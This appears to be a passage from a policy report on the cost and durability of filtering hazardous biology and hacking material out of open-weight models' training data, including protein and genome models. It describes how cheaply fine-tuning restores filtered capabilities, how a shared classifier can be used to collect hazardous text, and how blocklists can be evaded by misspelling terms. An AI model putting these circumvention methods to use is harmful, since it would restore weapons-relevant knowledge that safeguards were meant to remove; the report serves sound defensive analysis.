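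That start-up shouldn't have to repeat all of the original developer's tests. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting only what a material change, such as new training data or new tools, could affect. A company that trained the model on customer-service transcripts could rerun a benchmark, but one that trained it on virology papers would need much more testing. The original tests may not cover the virology model. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss excluded the scenario in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

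### Free and shared testing

Anyone can run WMDP-Bio and the public parts of LAB-Bench, so a small developer can benefit from millions of dollars of other people's work and pay only to run the questions. However, public questions can leak into training data, which inflates scores. Organisations also keep some of the most useful tests private, either because the questions are hazardous or because publishing them would make the scores less reliable.

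GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. A small developer that wants to show its model adds little to what is already available therefore has to test the other models itself instead of reusing larger companies' scores. This costs little for a multiple-choice test but much more when experts have to grade the answers.

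Government institutes test some open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, has evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's models. These are prominent models from leading Chinese developers, and a volunteer project can't assume it would get the same attention. The UK AI Security Institute worked with EleutherAI on its filtering study, so research collaboration may be a more realistic way for a small group with something new to test to get an institute's help.

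Non-profit evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI have the right skills, but their best-documented work has been for well-funded companies that can pay them or give them early access to important models. Thinking Machines said in July 2026 that it would soon offer grants for safety research on Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Such grants could pay for computing, but that is already the part of testing that small developers can most easily afford.

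Once the weights are public, outsiders can also test a model without the developer's permission. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) examined Kimi K3's dual-use knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things, and ran three other companies' models under the same protocol. Outside testing like this costs the developer nothing, but the results arrive too late to stop the release.

Sharing would save the most money on laboratory trials. METR suggests that AI companies could pool their money or that government institutes could run the trials, perhaps twice a year. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the organisers have recruited participants. METR proposes this schedule for companies that can tighten their safeguards if a trial later reveals a problem, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. A small developer could still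 use the results from stronger models, since if a trial shows no danger in a much more capable model, that is some evidence that the developer's own model is safe to publish.

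## How much protection does an affordable filter buy?

EleutherAI's filter removed half of its model's hazardous biology knowledge by one test and most of it by another. It also withstood far more fine-tuning than unlearning does. But the longest attack on these models cost only about $50 in computing, and filtered knowledge is even easier to restore in protein and genome models.

### What the filter removed

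WMDP-Bio can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer to every question scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Small developers who use the test should do the same, or they may mistake good guessing for knowledge of virology.

On the remaining questions, the most effective filter lowered the model's score from 43% to 34%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed half of the model's advantage over guessing, or about 78 correct answers. On the completion version, it removed about 84% of the advantage. Some of the filtered model's multiple-choice score may come from test-taking skill.

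EleutherAI's page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* shows that annealing raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38% to 43%. The increase probably came from scientific papers, which made up nearly a quarter of the annealing data. A developer who filters the pretraining data and then adds unfiltered papers at the end could lose much of the benefit. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model lowered its multiple-choice score to 25% and its MMLU score by about three points.

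The filter gave much less protection when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document with a search tool gains little from having a model find it. But a capable model could still help someone who can find the document but can't understand it. Filtered models can still use documents they are given, and this weakness will matter more as models get better at doing their own research. It can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which can connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers and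 give only vetted users access.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP proxy papers for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, and report that the models' WMDP-Bio scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Unlearning, by contrast, usually fails within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one of these runs takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. At $5 an hour, that is $50, and the paper concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The $50 figure looks right, because training on the same number of tokens at EleutherAI's own speed would take about nine hours on an H100.

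However, the run did not fully reverse the safeguard, since the filtered models were still behind at the end. Nobody has published the cost of closing the gap completely, so the estimate of under $100 could be too low. Any underestimate is unlikely to matter, because an attack ten times as long would still cost only $500. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

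The developer spends 20 to 160 times as much on running the filter as the attacker spends on the attack. The filter costs about $1,000 to run if the team organises the work well, and $7,900 at the speed EleutherAI achieved.

### Whether suitable data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues think attackers will have more trouble finding good training text than paying for chips. Their attacks used papers that WMDP's developers had already selected. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, so they suggest a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Text about actual weapons would be harder to assemble than the harmless proxy papers. The $50 estimate is for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

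This is a good argument about people with no training in biology. They would struggle to tell which papers matter, and fine-tuning a filtered model on unrelated text such as Wikitext doesn't help them.

A filter gives less protection against a trained biologist or an organised group. Part of the $200,000 went on test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and much of the relevant knowledge is in published research. Nobody has measured how much worse an attack works with a hastily gathered collection than with an expert one, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that to future work.

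A person who can pick out the right papers may also need the model less, in which case the attack is less useful to them and the filter does less to stop them. The filter probably protects most against people who have some computer skills but little knowledge of biology, as long as nobody else publishes a restored version of the model.

### Protein models

Organism labels make sequence databases easy to filter, but they also make the removed data easy for others to find. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about scarce data therefore hardly applies to biological models.

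The protein paper has the best evidence. Its researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models that learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

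They tried four filters, each removing everything that the narrower ones removed:

| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and their relatives | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

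Deciding what to remove took little manual work. The researchers combined a public classification of organisms with a database of which viruses infect which hosts, and they report correcting only about a dozen entries by hand. The widest filter also needed a search for similar sequences. With 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter had almost two-thirds of the widest filter's effect on viral proteins while removing about one sequence in 900.

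The next table shows how the effect changes with model size. The second and last columns are for the widest filter, and the second is converted from the paper's prediction errors. The third column is for the filter that removes all viruses. It shows the change in a score for how well the model ranks the effects of mutations in viral proteins. A score of 0 means no relation to laboratory measurements, and 1 means perfect agreement.

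| Parameters | Fall in the probability given to the correct amino acid in viral proteins | Change in the viral mutation score | Cost of restoring viral prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | 0.6% | +0.001 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 2% | −0.002 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 8% | −0.019 | About $1 |
| 650 million | 15% | −0.068 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 23% | −0.124 | $47–79 |

The filter worked well at removing knowledge of viral proteins while leaving the models almost exactly as good at non-viral ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model, predictions of which parts of a viral protein touch each other became 2.8 percentage points less precise, while the same predictions for non-viral proteins improved slightly.

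The filter worked unevenly across viruses, though. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77% of the damage to viral prediction. At 650 million, performance on influenza A barely changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more ability for the filter to remove. A developer who reports only an average could therefore mislead readers about protection against the viruses that most worry biosecurity specialists.

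Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this costs $47 to $79, based on 12 to 20 hours on an H100 at $4 an hour. Training that model from scratch would cost about $20,000 on the same assumptions, so undoing the filtering costs roughly 0.3% as much. For the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on most human viruses cost $2 or less. The last column of the table covers viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses.

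Fine-tuning for ordinary scientific work can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed a third of the original gap on viral mutations in one benchmark and almost two-thirds in another. EleutherAI's language models showed no such recovery when trained on Wikitext, although proteins from different organisms have more in common with each other than Wikipedia articles do with virology papers.

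These results come from one training run per model and from a design that is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. The researchers also stopped training well before ESM-2's original developers did, while the effect of filtering was still growing, so the effect would probably be larger in a fully trained model. All their scores measure prediction, and nobody has worked out how much a change in these scores changes the risk of a biological attack.

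### Genome models

Evo 2 is a more prominent case because its developers released it openly after excluding many viral genomes from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that exclusion held up in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Researchers fine-tuned the model on some human viruses and tested it on a closely related species left out of the training data. After 0.72 hours on an H100, which costs about $2, it predicted that species' genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. More distant relatives were harder to predict. In one viral family, 20 times as many training steps reduced the prediction error by only about a fifth, and in another, 40 times as many made no significant difference.

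A longer fine-tuning run of 28.9 hours, or about $79, raised Evo 2's mutation score on human viruses from 0.03 to 0.16, close to the score of an ESM-2 model trained on unfiltered data. Wei and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations without any fine-tuning and got predictions about as good as ESM-2's. A developer who tests only a model's normal output could miss useful information in its activations.

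Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2, and ESM-2 has a different design and reads proteins instead of DNA, so matching ESM-2's score doesn't establish how much capability the filter removed or how much fine-tuning restored. In tests by ESM3-open's developers, removing viral data substantially damaged that protein model's predictions about viral mutations and did little harm elsewhere, but the tests didn't cover fine-tuning. The ESM-2 experiments address both questions by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered copy before and after fine-tuning.

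In their summary for Princeton University, Wei and colleagues caution that mutation scores of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse. If an unfiltered model is too weak to help an attacker, removing its viral data prevents little immediate harm. The benefit would come later, if developers filtered the data for much better models in the same way.

Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic. Evo 2 fits this pattern, since it trained on a vast range of other genomes and needed only a few examples to learn a new virus. But the ESM-2 models recovered cheaply even after the researchers removed every virus from the training data, so a broad filter does not guarantee lasting protection.

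### How protection changes with size

Filtering removes more ability from larger models. In the protein experiments, the loss on viral proteins grew at every step up in size because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36% as much skill as the unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they filtered medical text from language models' training data.

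There is less agreement about how hard larger models are to restore. The protein models needed more computation and more tokens as they grew. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover. These results can be reconciled because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas every protein model trained on the same amount. Recovery can require more computation as models grow but a smaller share of the original training computation, if the original training computation grows faster.

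*DETER* gives more worrying results for language models. A model with 113 million parameters, trained on data without medical documents, needed 130,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model. A model about nine times the size needed only 100,000. At EleutherAI's training speed, an H100 could process that much text in about two seconds.

EleutherAI's models withstood roughly 3,000 times as many tokens of further training as the models in *DETER*, and nobody has fully explained the difference. EleutherAI's models were bigger, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with questions, while *DETER* measured how well its models predicted medical papers. A model might get better at predicting papers by learning their style and common phrases before it learns many facts. If so, *DETER* overstates how quickly useful knowledge returns. Otherwise, filtering may give language models with up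 to a billion parameters almost no resistance to relearning what was removed.

The same study describes a cheap way to make the removed knowledge harder to recover. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. For the model with about a billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery from 100,000 to 2.09 million. If the extra steps were as large as the ordinary ones, they would add about 2% to the cost of training, or less than $1,000 for a model like EleutherAI's. The developer can reuse the documents that the filter removed, so it needs no new labels. However, an H100 can still process 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

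Filtering is poor value for small models because it adds the largest percentage to their training costs, removes the least ability and is the cheapest to undo. Filtering out viral data made almost no difference to the 8-million-parameter protein model, which had little ability worth removing.

Small developers sometimes work with large models, however. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, and a start-up can fine-tune a model that cost someone else millions of dollars to train. The protein researchers think reversal could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost of reversal kept rising as it did between their two biggest models, it would reach $10,000 at about 200 billion to 4 trillion parameters. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond a few models, and few small developers could train a model of that size.

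### Whether a modest obstacle is enough

Filtering can still be worth a few thousand dollars even if it reduces risk only slightly. Suppose a model-assisted attack would do $10 billion of damage. A filter that costs $7,900 to run would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of that attack by about one in 1.3 million. Most people who download a model will never collect virology papers and retrain it. Filtering stops them from getting the knowledge with a clever prompt, and in language models it seems to prevent them from restoring it by accident. Developers of biological models can get whatever protection filtering offers for almost no money.

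This argument fails if a similar model without a filter is free to download. An attacker would then use that model instead, and the $7,900 a volunteer project spent on filtering would not stop them.

The case against a legal duty to filter is therefore stronger than the case against filtering. A duty would also make developers pay for labels, testing and paperwork, and it would apply to many models that add no risk. It could do harm if regulators or developers treated filtered models as safe to publish, since someone could restore the filtered capabilities of a 3-billion-parameter protein model for less than $80. The protein researchers conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to models or to hazardous sequence data may also be necessary.

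For text models like EleutherAI's, the evidence supports filtering as a sensible precaution for developers who can afford it, but not yet as a requirement for every small developer. For protein and genome models, filtering is cheap enough to make sense as a default, but it provides too little protection to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Better experiments could change this. The most useful one would be to fine-tune the same filtered language model on several collections of text, ranging from papers a non-expert gathered in a day to a set chosen by specialists. If only the specialists' collection restored the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues would be right about the obstacle, and a duty would be easier to defend. If the non-expert's papers restored nearly as much, $50 would be a fair estimate of what it costs to reverse the filtering. Researchers could test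 this safely with a stand-in subject such as medicine, and should continue each run until the filtered model matches the unfiltered one.

They also need to repeat the tests on larger models, using factual questions as well as text prediction. Casper and colleagues note that models which learn efficiently from few examples may need much more thorough filtering. If so, the protection EleutherAI measured at 6.9 billion parameters could shrink in better models, although the protein results suggest the opposite.

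The behavior of would-be attackers is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers could watch for people publishing restored versions of filtered models, but so far there is little activity to observe. EleutherAI's page for its unfiltered model showed 225 downloads in a month, and the developers say none of the models in the series is intended for practical use. A filtered model that many people wanted to use would be a much better test.

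## Could shared classifiers and cleaned datasets spread the practice?

Sharing could remove most of the cost of filtering biology from English web text. A developer starting from scratch might pay $43,000 for labels and computing. If 20 developers split the cost of one cleaned corpus, each would pay about $2,200. So far, developers have shared code and labels more than cleaned corpora, and most say little about whether or how they filter. Sharing a classifier also creates a risk, because people can use it to collect hazardous text instead of removing it.

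### Who filters now

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, one per organisation, and of several image and video models that people often use for deepfakes. Six of the ten organisations mention selecting or removing training data for safety, including all five American developers but only one of the four Chinese developers. The table combines some of these findings with other disclosures.

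| Developer | Model | What it says about removing harmful data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM (US) | Granite 3.3 | A dedicated section |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | A paragraph |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron Nano | A paragraph |
| Microsoft (US) | Phi-4 | A paragraph |
| Google (US) | Gemma 3 | One to three sentences |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3 | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-R1 | No mention |
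| Z.AI (China) | GLM-4.5 | No mention |
| GSAI-ML (China, academic) | LLaDA-8B | No mention |
| LG AI Research (South Korea) | EXAONE Deep | No mention |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | FLUX image models | One to three sentences |
| Stability AI (UK) | Stable Diffusion 1.x | No mention |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Subject, training stages and effect on one test |
| EleutherAI (non-profit) | Deep Ignorance models | Method, amount removed, effect and code |
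| Arc Institute (US, non-profit) | Evo 2 | Which viruses it left out |

The first twelve rows show how much each developer wrote, which may have little to do with how much data it removed. Casper and colleagues counted any data curation for safety, so a sentence about removing pornography counts as much as one about virology. Some of the longer passages describe later safety training instead of pretraining data. A developer may filter without mentioning it. Z.AI didn't mention filtering in its report on GLM-4.5, for example, but it later co-wrote the framework that urges developers to reduce risk before pretraining.

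Kyle O'Brien and his co-authors complained in a 2025 article that developers had published little about their filtering. Some reported filtering for safety, but according to the article, none described their methods, how much data they removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish a model's weights. Without details of the filtering, nobody outside the company can judge whether that reason is a good one.

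In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the missing details, though for hacking rather than biology. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general midtraining data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

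Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the removed material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% in Moonshot's tests, so an attacker could use that model instead.

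The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming much more than making a biological virus overlaps with ordinary conversation.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. A developer can meet that standard with very little filtering if closed models are far enough ahead. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

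The comparison is still useful, and other large developers could easily publish one like it. But it doesn't help a small developer build a filter, because Moonshot didn't explain how it found the security material or how much it removed.

Safety training after pretraining is separate from filtering and leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights in October 2026.

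### What a small developer can reuse

For biology, a small developer can start with EleutherAI's work. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, their models, and their pretraining and annealing mixes, which contain 500 billion and 50 billion tokens. The linked mixes appear to be unfiltered, so a developer who wants filtered data still has to run the filter. The expert labels come with the WMDP papers.

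For cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is the data published with *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), a security assistant built at universities in the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Italy. The team, which also published its models and code, wanted to teach the subject, but a developer could use the data as examples of text to remove.

| Resource | Subject and language | Access | Known use |
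| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI's filtering code | Hazardous biology, English | Public | EleutherAI's own models |
| EleutherAI's training mixes | General text and science, mostly English | Public | EleutherAI's own models |
| WMDP's hazardous biology papers | Biology, English | On registration | EleutherAI's filter and unlearning research |
| RedSage's collection | Cybersecurity, mostly English | Public | RedSage's own models |
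| Protein databases with organism labels | Proteins, including viral ones | Public | Filtering experiments on ESM-2 models |

General web corpora have usually had some safety cleaning. Casper and colleagues describe blocking websites known for adult or toxic content as common, though not standardised, but this removes little hazardous scientific material. Although EleutherAI started from DCLM, a carefully cleaned corpus, its blocklist and classifier together still flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

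RedSage's collection is too broad to serve as a filter without further work, because it includes general security frameworks and manuals for command-line tools as well as hacking techniques. A model trained without any of it would be poor at programming. The RedSage team labeled 4,032 of its hand-picked documents as offensive skills, and these would be a better starting point. For chemical and nuclear weapons, a small developer has nothing comparable to the WMDP biology papers.

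Licences can also complicate sharing. DCLM and FineWeb allow commercial use with attribution, but their licences cover the compilation, and the people who wrote the web pages keep their copyright. EleutherAI's classifier learned partly from labels that Llama 3.3 produced. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to begin the model's name with "Llama", which could apply even to a small classifier. A firm that trains a classifier on the WMDP papers should also check whether the access terms let it publish the result.

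There is little sign that developers outside research use shared classifiers or cleaned datasets. The clearest adoption is in biology, where *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls filtering the safeguard of choice. Biology also had freely available labels before anyone thought of using them for safety.

### What sharing saves

By earlier estimates, labels for a new subject cost about $33,000, computing for set-up costs up to $2,500, and filtering 550 billion tokens costs $7,900. A developer working alone would therefore spend up to about $43,400, roughly what EleutherAI's model cost to train. If n developers share a classifier, each pays S/n + rD, where S is the set-up cost and rD is the cost of running the filter on its own data. If they share a cleaned corpus, each pays (S + rD)/n.

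| Arrangement, with 20 developers | Cost to each |
| --- | --- |
| Each builds and runs its own filter | $43,400 |
| They share a classifier and each runs it | $9,700 |
| They share one cleaned corpus | $2,200 |

Sharing a classifier saves most of the money because labels are the largest expense. Developers also need less expertise, since the classifier reflects somebody's judgement about where hazardous biology begins. But each developer still has to run the classifier, which for the smallest models can cost more than training. Developers who use a shared, cleaned corpus avoid that cost.

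Cleaning a much larger corpus would not be very expensive. Filtering the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM would cost about $55,000 at EleutherAI's speed, or $7,000 with the more efficient arrangement described earlier. Filtering FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens would cost between $28,000 and $215,000. One organisation could pay for this once, and every later user of the corpus would get the filtering for free. Start-ups that never pretrain a model would also benefit if the developers of their base models used the clean version.

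A shared corpus would also make claims about filtering easier to check. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove it left certain data out of a training run. These proofs take far too much computing for runs with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data. If a developer says it trained on a public corpus, outsiders can inspect that corpus, but they have to trust that the developer used nothing else.

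Most developers also train on data from outside the shared corpus. A start-up might add 300 million tokens of its own documents, which would still need filtering. Running a shared classifier over them would cost only about $4 at EleutherAI's speed, but a biotechnology firm's documents may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so it could misjudge them. Developers also commonly train on text written by a larger model. If that model knows hazardous virology, its answers could restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed, and the classifier might miss them if they don't resemble the papers and web pages it was trained on.

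Sharing saves less on testing. If somebody has already trained a model on the cleaned corpus and attacked it, a developer building a similar model has a good idea of what to expect. But a larger model, a different annealing mix or lengthy further training could change the result, so the developer would still need to run at least the cheap tests. A shared biology filter also doesn't help with chemistry or hacking, where somebody has to pay for new labels.

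### The same classifier can collect hazardous text

A classifier ranks documents by how closely they match a subject, and a developer can use that ranking either to delete the closest matches or to keep them. EleutherAI used ModernBERT to remove biology text, and Suryanto and colleagues used a smaller version of the same model to gather cybersecurity text.

They ran their classifier over FineWeb and found about 125 million relevant documents, containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the corpus. To stop their model from forgetting other subjects, they mixed in general educational text. They then removed near-duplicates and, to reduce computation, trained on only about 11.7 billion of the remaining tokens. With this data and further training on synthetic conversations, their 8-billion-parameter model beat comparable models by up to 5.59 points on security tests.

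The classifier has about 150 million parameters. If it processed every token in FineWeb, the search took about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of what EleutherAI used to train one language model. A well-equipped university could run such a search. The team built a tool for people who defend networks, but anyone who wanted to undo a filter like Moonshot's could train on the same public collection.

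An attacker interested in biology would need much less text. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their longest attack. Their two-stage filter flagged 0.94% of documents. If those documents are of average length, an attacker would have to search about 32 billion tokens of web text to find that many. This would cost about $470 at EleutherAI's speed and $60 if done efficiently.

That is a problem for EleutherAI's case for filtering, which relies partly on suitable data being hard to get. A published classifier would make the data easier to find and so weaken the protection it was built to provide. The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, since random web pages that mention the right viruses may teach a model much less than the papers that experts chose for WMDP, though nobody has tested how much less.

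EleutherAI responded by publishing the code and withholding the removed documents. Withholding them helps only if an attacker can't recreate them. Retraining the classifier would take only $8 to $80 of computing, so keeping its weights secret would not stop someone who had the labelled papers. The labels are the part most worth protecting, and registration gives WMDP's developers some control over who has them.

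A cleaned corpus has a similar weakness if the original is public, because anyone can compare the two versions and recover everything the filter removed. A crude filter hides the hazardous documents better than a precise one. Most of what EleutherAI's blocklist removes when used alone is probably harmless, so someone who compared the versions would still have to sort through millions of documents.

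I think the risk of pointing attackers to hazardous documents is acceptable for the kind of biology in WMDP, which comes from published papers that a trained person can already find. It would be harder to accept for a collection on chemical weapons that experts had assembled from scattered sources, because an attacker might not be able to gather and sort that material alone. For such a subject, the filter's developer could keep the labels and classifier private, clean corpora for other developers, and avoid publishing a corpus that differs from a public one only in lacking the hazardous documents.

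### Evading a public filter

People can study a public filter and look for ways around it. Someone could misspell the terms on EleutherAI's blocklist, or use no more than one of them on a page, so that the page goes straight into the training data.

Evasion is a serious problem for spam filters, but less so here. A person who writes hazardous text for a model to learn must already have the information. They could spread it faster by fine-tuning an open-weight model and publishing the result than by posting web pages and hoping that a developer collects them. Evasion is a bigger concern for filters on a chatbot's answers, because the person evading those filters wants information they don't have.

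Accidental misses matter more, such as a lecture transcript that describes a technique without naming it or a Korean article that uses none of the English terms. Publishing the filter helps because outsiders can run it on documents they know well and report the ones it misses. OpenAI didn't publish its filter for gpt-oss, so outsiders can't work out why it had so little effect.

### Keeping a filter up to date

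A blocklist made from papers published before 2024 won't contain the name of a virus discovered in 2026. Most of the cost of updating it is labour. At the earlier estimate of 10,000 tokens per paper, using Llama 3.3 70B to extract terms from 1,000 new papers would cost less than $20, while having two experts read them would cost about $16,500.

Somebody has to be responsible for these updates. Research groups often publish code with a paper and then stop maintaining it, and a volunteer project that downloads a three-year-old filter may not realise what it misses. Slow updates may be tolerable in biology, because most of the important techniques are old. But in cybersecurity, Moonshot tests its models on recently disclosed flaws, and a filter that recognises particular flaws by name could be out of date within months.

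Cleaned datasets also go out of date. If an organisation cleans FineWeb once and FineWeb's publishers then add a new year of web pages, the clean version will lack those pages. Filtering only the new pages costs much less than starting again, but until that is done, a developer who wants the latest data will be tempted to use the unfiltered version.

### Shared mistakes and who makes the decisions

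A shared filter leaves the same gaps in every model that relies on it, whereas separately built filters make different mistakes. Casper and colleagues list biased content moderation among the known difficulties of cleaning web text, and C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, is a good example. Google removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, which employees of the photo agency Shutterstock had compiled for another purpose. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this had removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% in white American English. Many developers trained on C4 and inherited this filtering, probably without ever examining it.

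A biology filter could do similar damage to less visible groups of users. EleutherAI's sample of removed documents suggests that such a filter might remove too much about hepatitis B or antibiotics. If it does, every model trained on the filtered data would be weak on those subjects, including for doctors in the countries where they matter most. Small developers would be less likely to notice the gap than large companies, which could correct it with their own data.

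The field already depends heavily on the judgement of one group, WMDP's developers. They chose the papers that trained EleutherAI's classifier and wrote the test that most researchers use to check whether filtering or unlearning worked. If they drew the line between hazardous and safe knowledge in the wrong place, a filter could repeat the mistake and still score well on their test. They consulted many experts, but they had no public mandate to classify viral vector research as hazardous.

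One solution is to publish a hazard score for each document instead of deleting anything. A company that serves biologists could then remove only the documents with the highest scores, and a general chatbot company could remove more. Publishing scores would cost no more than deleting documents, because the classifier produces the scores anyway. But a public list would show attackers which documents are most hazardous. The publisher could instead offer two or three versions of the dataset, each filtered at a different threshold, and give the scores only to developers it has vetted. This gives small developers some choice, though someone could still learn roughly how a document scored by checking which versions contain it.

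Competition between filters would also help. If a European university and an American non-profit each maintained one, developers could look for filtering mistakes among the documents that only one filter removed. But two filters would need two sets of labels, which would reduce the saving from sharing.

### Cleaning LAION-5B

Developers of image models have already faced a similar problem with illegal images of child abuse. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images on the web with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train models including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 3,226 links to suspected child abuse images.

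Thiel found the abuse images in LAION's dataset without looking at them. LAION had published a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe, and he used these scores to decide where to search. He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that turns an image into a numerical fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Resizing an image barely changes its hash. A list of hashes lets an organisation recognise illegal images without possessing them.

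LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of links and hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford.

LAION paid little for the hardest part of the work, which was viewing and classifying images. Analysts at the child-protection organisations had spent years doing this, funded by governments, donors and internet companies. The Internet Watch Foundation charges its member companies according to their size, so small firms pay less for the same lists. The organisations share their lists only with bodies they approve, but anyone who qualifies for Re-LAION-5B gets data already checked against those lists.

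The arrangement suits small developers well because specialists make the difficult judgements once and keep the sensitive list private, and a dataset publisher applies it for everyone else. Its main failure was that the filtering came too late. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year and a half before Thiel's report, and withdrawing it did not delete the copies people had already downloaded or change the models they had trained. A publisher of text corpora would do better to filter before the first release.

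Hazardous biology would be harder to handle this way. A hash identifies copies of one known image, but the same laboratory method can appear in thousands of documents with different wording. The law also defines child abuse imagery, and no legitimate user of an image model needs it. LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million, while EleutherAI's two-stage filter flagged about one document in 106, including many that somebody would want to keep.

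A shared list of document hashes could still reduce the computing needed for filtering. EleutherAI's two-stage filter flagged about 3.9 million pretraining documents. At 16 bytes per hash, the list would take about 60 megabytes, and a developer could apply it to the same corpus in minutes without a GPU. But because the corpus is public, anyone with the list could also use it to find the flagged documents. Its holder would have to share it selectively, as child-protection organisations do with their hash lists.

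### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons material shows how a government can contribute expertise that private developers can't buy. Anthropic had worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to test what Anthropic's models knew. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to write synthetic conversations and build the classifier, so the NNSA didn't have to share classified designs or Anthropic its users' conversations.

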